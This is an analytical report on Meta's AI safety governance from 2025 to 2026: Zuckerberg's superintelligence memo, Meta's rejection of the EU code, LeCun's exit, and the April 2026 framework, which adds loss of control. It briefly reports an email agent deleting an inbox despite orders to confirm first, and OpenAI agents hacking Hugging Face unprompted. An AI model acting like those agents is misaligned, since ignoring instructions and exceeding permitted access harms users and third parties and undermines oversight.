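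By early 2026 Summer Yue was the lab's director of alignment and safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that she became briefly famous that February when OpenClaw, an AI agent she had allowed to manage her email, began deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The mistake harmed no one else, but it was a small example of the problem her team studied.

Yue was a director, a fairly senior position but well below Wang's. Under the framework in force until April 2026, an unnamed "leadership team" made release decisions, and Yue's post carried no veto. Her team could therefore make models safer and warn about problems, but it depended on others to act on the warnings.

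In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and some of their staff. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Friedman was mainly responsible for products, so two of the company's most prominent safety recruits would work for an executive with a strong interest in releasing products.

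The arrangement lasted about four months. On October 2, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting the Virtue employees go. Andy Stone, a spokesman, blamed a clash of working styles and said the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The lab was losing people in other areas too. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the prominent researcher's departure that September, weeks after the lab had hired Luke Metz, another senior researcher, from OpenAI. Wang was still in charge in November 2026, but the loss of the Virtue employees left Meta without several of the best-known people it had hired to work on AI safety.

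### Falling behind or changing its mind

Meta's weak position in AI is enough to explain why Zuckerberg founded the lab. He acted within weeks of Llama 4's failure and Behemoth's second delay. In the memo he wrote that Meta would start work on models that could "get to the frontier in the next year or so", which implied it was not there yet. The people he named had built the products Meta was losing to. He also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, an AI search company. Those two companies have little in common except talented staff, so he does not seem to have been choosing people for their opinions about risk.

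Zuckerberg does not seem to have founded the lab because he was newly worried about AI risk. He did not appoint a senior head of safety or mention safety when he announced the lab, and Meta did not add loss of control to its Frontier AI Framework until April 2026. He now said superintelligence was near, but he presented this to employees as an opportunity.

Most of the evidence for a change of belief comes from what the newcomers did next. In July 2025 Wang and a few other leaders of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead, according to a New York Times report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. The report relied on two people with knowledge of the discussion. Meta had finished training Behemoth but stopped testing it when the new lab began work, according to *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana.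 Zuckerberg had not approved a change. A Meta spokesperson said the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models, but added that it had never released everything it developed.

The Times did not report safety as the reason for a closed model, though a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* would be expected to favor one. Behemoth had performed poorly, and any new leader might have wanted to start again. Meta was also about to spend far more on its next models than it had on Llama, which made giving them away more expensive. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that he would reconsider openness if the model became more of the product. At the end of July 2025, as Nolan reported, Zuckerberg publicly mentioned safety as a reason to be careful about open-sourcing, but the commercial reasons were already in place.

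Meta hired the newcomers for other reasons, but their beliefs could still have influenced the company. Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, had told the public that losing control of AI was a fantasy, while his new boss, Alexandr Wang, had co-written a paper calling it the likely result of a reckless race. It was hard to tell whether Wang would act on that view while Meta had no model powerful enough to be worth withholding, and the new lab did not release its first model until April 2026.

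## The "personal superintelligence" memo, July 2025

On July 30, 2025, the day Meta reported its second-quarter results, Zuckerberg explained the new lab's purpose in *Personal Superintelligence*, a public memo of about 600 words. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring it to everyone. He also wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors that afternoon, he added a commercial reason for this caution, which explains more of what had changed since his 2024 letter.

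### Systems that improve themselves

Zuckerberg opened the memo by writing that over the previous few months Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but "undeniable", gave no example or measurement, and then claimed that superintelligence was in sight. His June memo to employees had described it as "coming into sight", and the new lab had released nothing between the two memos.

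He was more specific on the call, where he said that teams had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that help improve the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what people see. According to the official transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he called this "fairly profound", but added that it was happening "in low volume" and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

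This is some way from recursive self-improvement. An agent that finds a better way to rank posts improves Facebook's feed but not Llama 4, the model it runs on, so it gets no better at finding the next improvement. For the self-improvement to be recursive, the agents would have to improve that model, perhaps by discovering a better way to train it. Meta may have been working on that too. Zuckerberg told analysts that self-improvement was an important area of research, because a system smarter than people can't learn everything from people, but he didn't want to go into detail. The goal in his one example was also awkward, because the agents were supposed to raise "quality and engagement", and Russell had argued in 2019 that Facebook had already given its algorithms the wrong objective once.

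He had also become more confident that AI would advance quickly. He told the analysts that the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress had so far been the most accurate, and that the world would very probably look "pretty different" in a few years. In 2024 he had stressed that a shortage of power plants and data centres would slow AI down. LeCun still thought that scaling up language models would not produce even human-level AI.

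Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in the memo, but on the call he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". That is a very high bar, but nobody could use it as a test. When an analyst asked how outsiders could judge Meta's progress, he listed the quality of its staff and models, how fast its other AI systems were improving, and eventually its products. None of these would show whether superintelligence had arrived or was close. That is a problem for his safety promise, because he said Meta's concerns would grow as it approached "real superintelligence".

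### Personal instead of open

According to the memo, others in the industry, whom Zuckerberg didn't name, wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to direct toward their own goals. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. He also expected their main computers to be glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear.

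Zuckerberg exaggerated the difference between Meta and its rivals. OpenAI's ChatGPT was already an assistant that individuals directed, and on the earnings call he too promoted AI that automates paid work, such as creating advertisements and answering businesses' customers.

The choice between personal and central direction is about who gives a superintelligence its orders. It assumes the superintelligence would follow them, which people worried about loss of control doubt. It also leaves out what happens when someone's goals are bad. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg is out of ideas* (2025) pointed to deepfake pornography and harassment as things people already do with AI when nobody stops them, and found no sign that Zuckerberg had thought about this. The only disaster he described was that superintelligence might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He thought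 the outcome would probably be settled by the end of the decade, but did not explain why it would be settled so soon or why people couldn't reverse it later.

Zuckerberg also used "personal" partly as he had used "open" in 2024, to promise people power over AI. In the 2024 letter, people gained that power by downloading a model they could run and change themselves, whereas in the memo they gain it through glasses and apps. If the model behind the glasses runs on Meta's computers, the wearer can direct it only in ways Meta allows, and Meta can change it overnight. Zuckerberg could therefore keep promising to empower people even if Meta stopped releasing its best weights.

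Many readers were unimpressed. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* criticized Zuckerberg for not explaining how superintelligence would help humanity. Fortune (2025) described AI in smart glasses as a modest goal for so much money and suggested that Meta should at least mention curing cancer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that by "superintelligence" Zuckerberg meant "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs and algorithmic feeds", as quoted in AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*.

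If Mowshowitz was right, the safety passage hardly matters, because loss of control isn't a concern with a product like glasses. The examples in the memo and on the call support his reading. But Zuckerberg's definition of superintelligence and his interest in self-improvement suggest he meant something much more powerful, even if he mostly talked about what it would do for Meta's products.

### Two sentences on safety

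Zuckerberg addressed safety in two sentences. He wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what it open-sourced. Just before this passage, he wrote that the benefits should reach people as broadly as possible, and just after it, that a free society has to empower people.

Zuckerberg did not say what the new concerns were. If he meant misuse, keeping the model weights private would help a great deal. But he had opened the memo with systems that improve themselves, and keeping the weights private does much less to help people control those.

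The passage commits Meta to very little. It doesn't specify a test that a model must pass, a threshold or a decision-maker. It also doesn't mention the Frontier AI Framework, in which Meta had promised six months earlier not to release any model it rated high risk.

It was more significant as a concession. In the 2024 letter Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives, and now he was treating openness as a possible source of danger. He had already admitted to Patel in April 2024 that some models might be irresponsible to release, but he was answering a question about a change that might come. In 2025 he raised the subject himself and wrote that the concerns "will" arise. Transformer's otherwise scathing *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* called the passage a "glimmer of foresight".

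Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* reported that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models to the public, but Zuckerberg had not written that in the memo. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) was more careful and suggested only that Meta might play down its earlier promotion of open source.

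### "Primarily helping competitors"

On the call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed now that Meta was pursuing superintelligence and wanted a bigger return on its spending. Zuckerberg said it hadn't "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and not others, and that he expected it to keep sharing "leading open source models".

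He then gave two reasons Meta might change what it released. The first was that some models were becoming "so big that they're just not practical" for many other people to use, so Meta had to ask whether releasing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". The second was that as Meta approached real superintelligence, it would have to take a different set of safety concerns very seriously.

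Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared this answer with the 2024 letter, in which Zuckerberg dismissed the worry about competitors, arguing that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". So he had reversed his position on competition within a year, but on safety he was mostly repeating a condition he already held.

Zuckerberg's point about size is partly right. Hardly anyone can run a very large model at home, but cloud companies can run it and sell access, as he had wanted them to do with Llama. Size does weaken his old business case, because he had hoped outsiders would save Meta billions by finding cheaper ways to run Llama, and few outsiders can do that work if only a handful of rich companies can run the model.

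His expectation that Meta would keep releasing "leading" open models left room for the company to keep its best model closed, because "leading" could mean better than other open models. Earlier in July, when reporters asked about plans to close Behemoth, a spokesperson said Meta expected to train "a mix of open and closed models", according to TechCrunch, as quoted by AiNews.

### Safety, competition or continuity

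The best evidence that Zuckerberg was worried about safety is that he seems to have believed stronger systems were close. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, rather than decades, has more reason to be careful. He had also just put Wang in charge of Meta's AI, and Wang had co-written a paper urging companies to weigh each release separately. But Meta gave up nothing by talking about safety, and doing so gave it a respectable reason to hold back models, which might also be profitable. The concerns Zuckerberg mentioned on the call were also about the future, and were hardly a reason to hold back any model Meta had in July 2025.

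The best evidence for the commercial explanation is Zuckerberg's own remark about competitors, which applied to models Meta was already building. Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and Anmuth thought its guidance implied more than $100 billion in 2026. Susan Li, the finance chief, told investors not to expect meaningful revenue from generative AI in either year. That gave Meta an obvious reason not to hand its most expensive model to its rivals. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that the day's announcements helped Meta through an awkward change of strategy, which investors might otherwise have taken as an admission that giving Llama away was a mistake.

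In her report on the memo, Nolan recalled Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta, unlike its rivals, doesn't lose sales by giving a model away. Even so, Meta might not want a rival to use that model to build a better assistant.

Zuckerberg preferred the third explanation, that not much had changed. The record partly supports him. He had told Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything, and the framework had set written conditions on releases. But those conditions were so broad that almost any decision would have been consistent with them. From Llama 2 to Llama 4, the best language models Meta offered had all been downloadable, and in July 2025 it was unclear whether the next one would be.

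Competition seems the best explanation of the change, because his argument about it was what had changed. He was probably also sincere about safety, since he had accepted for more than a year that some future model might be too dangerous to release. Meta's later actions don't settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, it released models trained using a larger one that it kept closed. A company would do that either to protect its best product or because it thought the larger model was more dangerous.

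### Refusing the European code

Meta's willingness to accept outside checks it could not change on its own was a better test of its concern for safety. It had rejected some such checks twelve days before the memo.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models like Llama, which can do many different tasks. On July 10, 2025, the EU published a voluntary code on how to fulfil those duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 companies.

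Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18 that Meta would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he said, as quoted in Kroet (2025), *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he didn't name them. He thought the code would hold back advanced AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on such AI. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to the financial site TipRanks. In February he had called the requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported.

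The safety chapter would have filled most of the gaps in the memo. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts the text on its site as *Safety & Security Chapter*, and compared the code with companies' own policies in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The table draws on both documents and on Meta's framework.

| | Meta's framework in July 2025 | The EU safety chapter |
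|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud; chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | Whether a model uniquely enables a threat scenario or gives significant uplift | Measurable levels based on what the model can do, plus a safety margin |
| Who is responsible | An unnamed "leadership team" | Specified people at every level, with a board committee or independent body overseeing them |
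| Audit | Not mentioned | Someone who assures the board that the process works, with outside auditors where appropriate |
| Reporting | Model cards and research papers | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office before release |

If Meta had signed the code, it would have had to define a measurable level of unacceptable ability, in biology for example, before releasing the weights of a powerful new model. Its own staff would then have had to test the model. Qualified outsiders would have had to test it too, unless Meta couldn't find any or the model was no riskier than one it had already cleared. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most such tests. Meta would also have had to leave a safety margin in case the testers missed some of the model's abilities or users got around its safeguards.

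If the risk was still unacceptable, Meta could not go ahead until it had reduced the risk. If the risk was acceptable, Meta would have to explain why to the AI Office and describe how it had made the decision. It would also have to send all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For Llama 4, Meta had published no results from its tests on biological and chemical weapons.

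Meta had one good reason to find the chapter harder to comply with than its rivals did. A company that signs must consider how it releases a model and use safeguards strong enough to withstand attacks such as retraining. It may also have to withdraw or recall a model, which Meta can't do once people have the weights. The code lists initially withholding a model's weights as an example of a safeguard.

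But the code doesn't forbid open weights, and it makes some allowances for them. A company does not have to guard a model against theft if anyone can already download a stronger one. Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the code.

Kaplan's claim that the code exceeds the law is harder to judge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the safety chapter goes far beyond what companies were already doing, but that doesn't show that it goes beyond the Act. According to CSET, the chapter mainly fills in four of the Act's duties: testing models, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and keeping models secure. The Act states these duties briefly, so lawyers can reasonably argue about whether they require outside testers or a particular committee. Kaplan gave no example of the code demanding more than the Act does.

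Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed even though one of its executives had called the code a "step in the wrong direction" in February. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta could also have signed only that chapter if its real objections were to the chapters on copyright or transparency, but in September 2026 it was still not on the Commission's list of signatories.

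The refusal is evidence against the idea that safety was driving Meta's decisions in July 2025, because Meta had turned down the most detailed safety process on offer and kept its own vaguer one. It doesn't prove that Zuckerberg was insincere about safety. A company can take a risk seriously while disliking a particular set of rules, and Meta was fighting European regulators over several issues that summer, including its advertising.

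Meta also gained less freedom than Kaplan's statement might suggest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. Kroet reported that such companies could expect more inspections. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, three days after the memo. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

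## Yann LeCun's departure and what it changed, 2025–2026

On November 19, 2025, less than four months after Zuckerberg's memo, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start his own company. The following April, Meta added loss of control to its risk policy and released a closed model. Some of the change came before he left, and his own explanation for leaving concerns language models, research freedom and the aftermath of Llama 4, so the timing alone is not enough to conclude that he had been holding Meta back.

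### FAIR loses its independence

LeCun had disagreed with Meta's product teams about language models for years without leaving, partly because the company funded his research into an alternative. FAIR called this research Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, and Joelle Pineau led it until she left in 2025. Zuckerberg and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, supported it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of LeCun's 2026 talk at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris.

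In 2025 Wang became LeCun's boss, and FAIR was drawn into work on the short-term goals of Wang's TBD Lab. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish, a serious threat to a laboratory whose scientists had built their reputations on published work.

Storyboard18 reported that the October job cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR. Meta also closed the lab's robotics group. LeCun called the closure a strategic mistake in a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, adding that he didn't run FAIR and saw no reason to be upset.

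Meta's research priorities kept moving away from LeCun's. In June 2026 the company made Dawn Song, one of the founders it had just hired from Virtue AI, its vice president of AI research. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song saw "economically valuable" AI agents as the next frontier. That is a sensible aim for a company with products to sell, but it leaves less room for research that might take a decade to produce results.

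### The announcement and AMI Labs

LeCun had told colleagues by November 11, 2025, that he planned to leave Meta, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). He confirmed his plans on Facebook eight days later, writing that his new company would continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) research he and colleagues had pursued for several years (Channels TV, 2025). He called the creation of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, his proudest non-technical achievement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

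The break was not hostile. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta planned to become a partner of the new company, and in January LeCun said Meta might be its first customer. He didn't see the two as direct competitors, because Meta was working on language models and he was working on systems that understand the physical world.

The company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former colleague from Meta, is chief executive. In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) called this the largest seed round, or first major fundraising, in European history. The investors valued the company, then less than three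 months old, at $3.5 billion before their investment, so they received roughly 23% of it.

The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised is a lot for a start-up with no product, but Meta expected to spend more than 60 times as much on equipment and buildings in 2025 alone. In its announcement, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026), AMI Labs promises systems that can reason and plan and are "controllable and safe".

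### Why he left

LeCun gave his fullest reasons for leaving in a Financial Times interview, summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He described the people Meta had hired for its new lab as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that larger language models would lead to superintelligence. He thought many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop publicly calling these models a dead end, and he said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong".

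They might have wanted this because Zuckerberg had just spent billions of dollars to reach superintelligence with language models, while LeCun, the company's most famous scientist, was saying publicly that the approach wouldn't work.

LeCun also objected to having a manager direct his research. He called Wang a fast learner but "inexperienced", and said Wang had no background in research and no sense of what would attract or repel a researcher.

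Llama 4 was a less direct reason for LeCun's departure. He admitted that its published results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. In April 2025, Meta's head of generative AI had denied accusations of cheating. LeCun says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was not leaving over his own project. But Llama 4's failure led to the new organisation, where he eventually found it "politically difficult" to stay.

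LeCun also valued openness, and told MIT Technology Review that American AI companies were making a strategic mistake by becoming more secretive. He said it remained to be seen what Meta would do.

The disagreement about language models explains why LeCun wanted to work elsewhere, but not why he left when he did. He had held the same opinion for years and Zuckerberg had put up with it, but in 2025 Meta became less patient. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, argued that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next breakthrough to catch up with OpenAI. LeCun's description of FAIR's last months under the old arrangement supports this.

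No published account shows that LeCun left over a safety dispute. He called his boss inexperienced and his employer's results fudged, so he would probably have mentioned an important quarrel over catastrophic risk if there had been one. He considers language models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, which gave him a possible safety objection to Meta's plans. But he had told reporters much the same in 2023, and he did not give it as a reason for leaving.

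### What a world model is

The planning systems LeCun proposes depend on a world model, which predicts the results of actions. A language model can describe what happens when a cup falls off a table, because many people have written about falling objects. LeCun wants a system to learn this by watching things fall, as a baby does, and then to apply what it has learned to situations nobody has described.

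Such a system is hard to build by copying the method behind language models and training it to predict the next frame of a video. The method works for text because the model can assign a probability to every possible next word. Video has far too many possible next frames to list, and most of the detail in them is unpredictable. Anyone can foresee that the cup will break, but not where each piece will land, and a model that has to predict every pixel wastes much of its computation on details like these.

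LeCun's answer is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, which he created at Meta. An encoder, E, turns a stretch of video into a summary, a list of numbers much smaller than the video. A predictor, P, uses the summary of the video so far to predict the summary of what comes next. The model is trained to make the prediction P(E(*x*), *a*) as close as possible to E(*y*), where *x* is the video so far, *a* is an action and *y* is what follows.

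Because the system compares summaries instead of pixels, it can leave out where the pieces land and keep the fact that the cup broke. But the encoder could give every video the same summary, and then the predictor would always be right without the system having learned anything. Designers therefore have to add something to training that keeps the summaries informative.

A robot that has to put the cup on a shelf can then use the predictor to compare sequences of actions before it moves and reject any that would break the cup. LeCun argues that AI agents without this ability will inevitably make mistakes because they act without knowing what their actions will do.

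A world model would let LeCun's guardrails apply at this stage, but it would not make them reliable, because they can only catch harms that appear in the prediction, and JEPA deliberately leaves out some details. If the summary omits a detail that matters, such as a person standing behind a door, the robot may choose a harmful plan that seems to satisfy every rule.

AMI Labs plans to train its models on video, sound and sensor readings. LeCun's examples of customers include operators of steelworks and chemical plants, where a model could use data from thousands of sensors to learn how the whole plant behaves. He expected early versions within a year of his January 2026 interview and full-scale systems a few years later.

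LeCun told MIT Technology Review that language models might coordinate the other parts of a larger system. He disagrees with Wang's recruits about whether improving language models can produce human-level AI, and called the idea that it can "complete nonsense" in the WIRED interview *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*.

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that language systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic's Claude had solved a famous mathematical problem. This was awkward for LeCun because a system that only seemed clever could not have done it, though success in mathematics doesn't settle his claims about the physical world.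 He had predicted that the industry would recognise the need for a new approach by early 2027.

### Before and after

The order of events does not neatly fit the idea that LeCun's presence kept Meta from taking catastrophic risk seriously. If it had, Meta's policy should have stayed much the same until he left and then changed.

| Date | What Meta did | LeCun's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Published the Frontier AI Framework, without loss of control | Chief AI scientist |
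| June 2025 | Founded Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang | Remained at FAIR, with Wang as his new boss |
| July 2025 | Leaders of the new lab discussed a closed model; Zuckerberg promised care about open-sourcing | Still at FAIR |
| November 2025 | Confirmed plans to work with his start-up | Announced his departure |
| April 2026 | Added loss of control to its framework and released Muse Spark, a closed model | Executive chairman of AMI Labs |
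| August 2026 | Returned to open weights | Executive chairman of AMI Labs |

Meta first promised to withhold dangerous models nine months before LeCun announced his departure. Zuckerberg also expressed caution about open source, and the lab discussed a closed model, while LeCun was still there, so he evidently had not prevented either.

Meta released its first closed flagship after LeCun left, but it was probably working on one earlier. The Decoder's report on his January interview mentions two models in development, codenamed Mango and Avocado, which Meta planned to release in the first half of 2026. Training a leading model takes months of preparation. Meta could still have decided late in the process whether to release the weights, so the earlier work doesn't rule out LeCun having had some influence.

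The loss-of-control rules are a better candidate for a change caused by LeCun's departure, because Meta added them within about four months of his last day. But Wang, whose own paper had warned of the danger, had been in charge since June 2025, and Meta could follow other companies' policies. Zuckerberg also had his own doubts about loss of control, so he did not need LeCun to persuade him to leave it out of the first framework.

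Stronger evidence would be an early draft of the 2025 framework that included loss of control, along with a message from LeCun objecting to its inclusion. Testimony from colleagues that he blocked their proposal to add it would also help. Nobody has published such evidence or shown that he helped write the framework.

There is some evidence that LeCun influenced Meta's policy on openness. At VivaTech, he described weekly meetings in 2023 at which Meta's leaders argued over whether to release Llama 2. He and Bosworth pressed hard for release, and eventually Zuckerberg told them, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." This is LeCun's own recollection and it flatters him, but it describes his part in a specific decision. He has told no similar story about risk policy.

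LeCun's absence explains little of what happened in 2026, even on openness. Meta released a closed flagship model in April and returned to open weights in August, and he had left before both decisions.

His departure and the new risk rules more likely had a common cause. After Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg gave control of Meta's AI to people who believed that language models could lead to superintelligence. They had little use for a chief scientist who considered that approach a dead end. They also had more reason than he did to worry about losing control of their models, because they expected the models to become far more powerful.

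### What Meta lost and what stayed

When LeCun left, Meta lost the best-known scientist arguing that catastrophic risk was overblown. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. While he worked at Meta, his reputation gave the company's position a scientific authority that Zuckerberg could not.

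The company also lost someone who would argue for openness at senior meetings. When the journalist Steven Levy told him at VivaTech that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch for open AI, LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch," a pun on the free software toolkit that came out of Meta and is used by AI researchers everywhere.

Zuckerberg's attitude to catastrophic risk changed less. He was still rejecting "doom" in 2026, and in his August essay he relied on many holders of superintelligence to keep one another in check, an idea similar to LeCun's claim that good AI would defeat bad AI.

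Wang sounded more worried. In November 2026, after Claude's mathematical result, he warned that "we should not be okay with a handover of society to AI", Euronews reported. But people choose a handover, so this does not necessarily show that he feared losing control against everyone's wishes. LeCun also wanted people to remain in charge, and thought they very probably would. Wang was also criticising the direction of the AI industry while a rival was getting attention, so his warning is only modest evidence that Meta's leaders had become more afraid of losing control.

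### LeCun on risk in 2026

LeCun continued to dismiss catastrophic AI risk after leaving Meta. In the October 2026 interview with Forlini, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and later "crazy". He said that when Amodei and Sam Altman warn that AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and give the industry "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

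He blamed much of the fear on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has devoted much attention to AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". As evidence of Amodei's sympathies, he pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large funder associated with the movement. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Amodei has denied being an effective altruist and that Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Amodei's family ties do not show whether his warnings are correct.

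At VivaTech, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, and considered it arrogant to think that only a few people could be trusted to control AI. French Tech Journal's account gives no example of a law that Anthropic had asked for. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which his former boss co-wrote, may come closest to what he described, since it proposes a ban on releasing certain model weights.

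The comparison with printing depends on his claim that language models spread knowledge without creating any. Claude's solution to the mathematical problem is a counterexample. AI agents can also take actions of their own, which a book cannot.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, without a person directing them, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He thought the companies had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes because many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

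US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible. An OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that the labs were bad at security, but saw this as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

The facts better support the researcher's conclusion. An agent that breaks into another company's computers while doing what it was asked closely resembles Russell's coffee robot, which LeCun had dismissed as a fantasy.

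LeCun can fairly answer that people survived the mistake and can learn from it, as he had always said they would. The agents were far from superintelligent, and better sandboxes might have stopped them. But he had been confident because he expected developers to be careful before they gave a system power, and by his own account many weren't careful.

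## The Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta now counts more models as dangerous, promises to publish more about how it tests them, and for the first time treats loss of control as a catastrophic risk. But it no longer promises to stop developing the most dangerous models or to withhold the next most dangerous ones. It can develop the former and release the latter once it decides its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

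Meta announced the new version on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model. The announcement called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" but did not mention the softer consequences, though the change log at the end of the framework lists them.

| | February 2025 (version 1.1) | April 2026 (version 2) |
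|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Models | Those that exceed (or, in another passage, match) the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models or the most advanced ones; those that match a model Meta has already found dangerous; those trained with at least 10^26 operations |
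| Test for high risk | Gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Could substantially contribute to a threat scenario once deployed |
| Test for critical risk | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate this | Could substantially contribute to a scenario during development, or could uniquely enable one once deployed and Meta cannot mitigate this |
| Measure for high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
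| Measure for critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Who decides | An unnamed "leadership team" | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Reporting | Model cards and research papers | Preparedness reports, summaries of internal-use risk for authorities, and a model spec |

### What became stricter

Under the 2025 framework, a model was critical only if an attack would not happen without it. Under the 2026 framework, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. Several models can be material factors in the same attack, so Meta can no longer clear its own model just by pointing out that a rival's model would have enabled the same attack.

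The change log overstates the revision when it says that Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. The 2025 test for high risk was already "significant uplift", and it is unclear whether the new test, "a material factor", sets a higher or lower threshold. The framework is clearly stricter for models still in development, which can now be rated critical risk without meeting the "uniquely enable" standard.

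Meta also changed the baseline it compares models with, and the change log doesn't mention this. In 2025 an outcome counted as new only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools. Meta now adds "but without access to general-purpose AI". In its hacking scenarios, Meta used to compare the cost of an attack with black-market prices, and now compares it with the cost in a world without frontier AI. This is an improvement, because a baseline that includes rivals' models rises with every release. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group can still use existing AI models.

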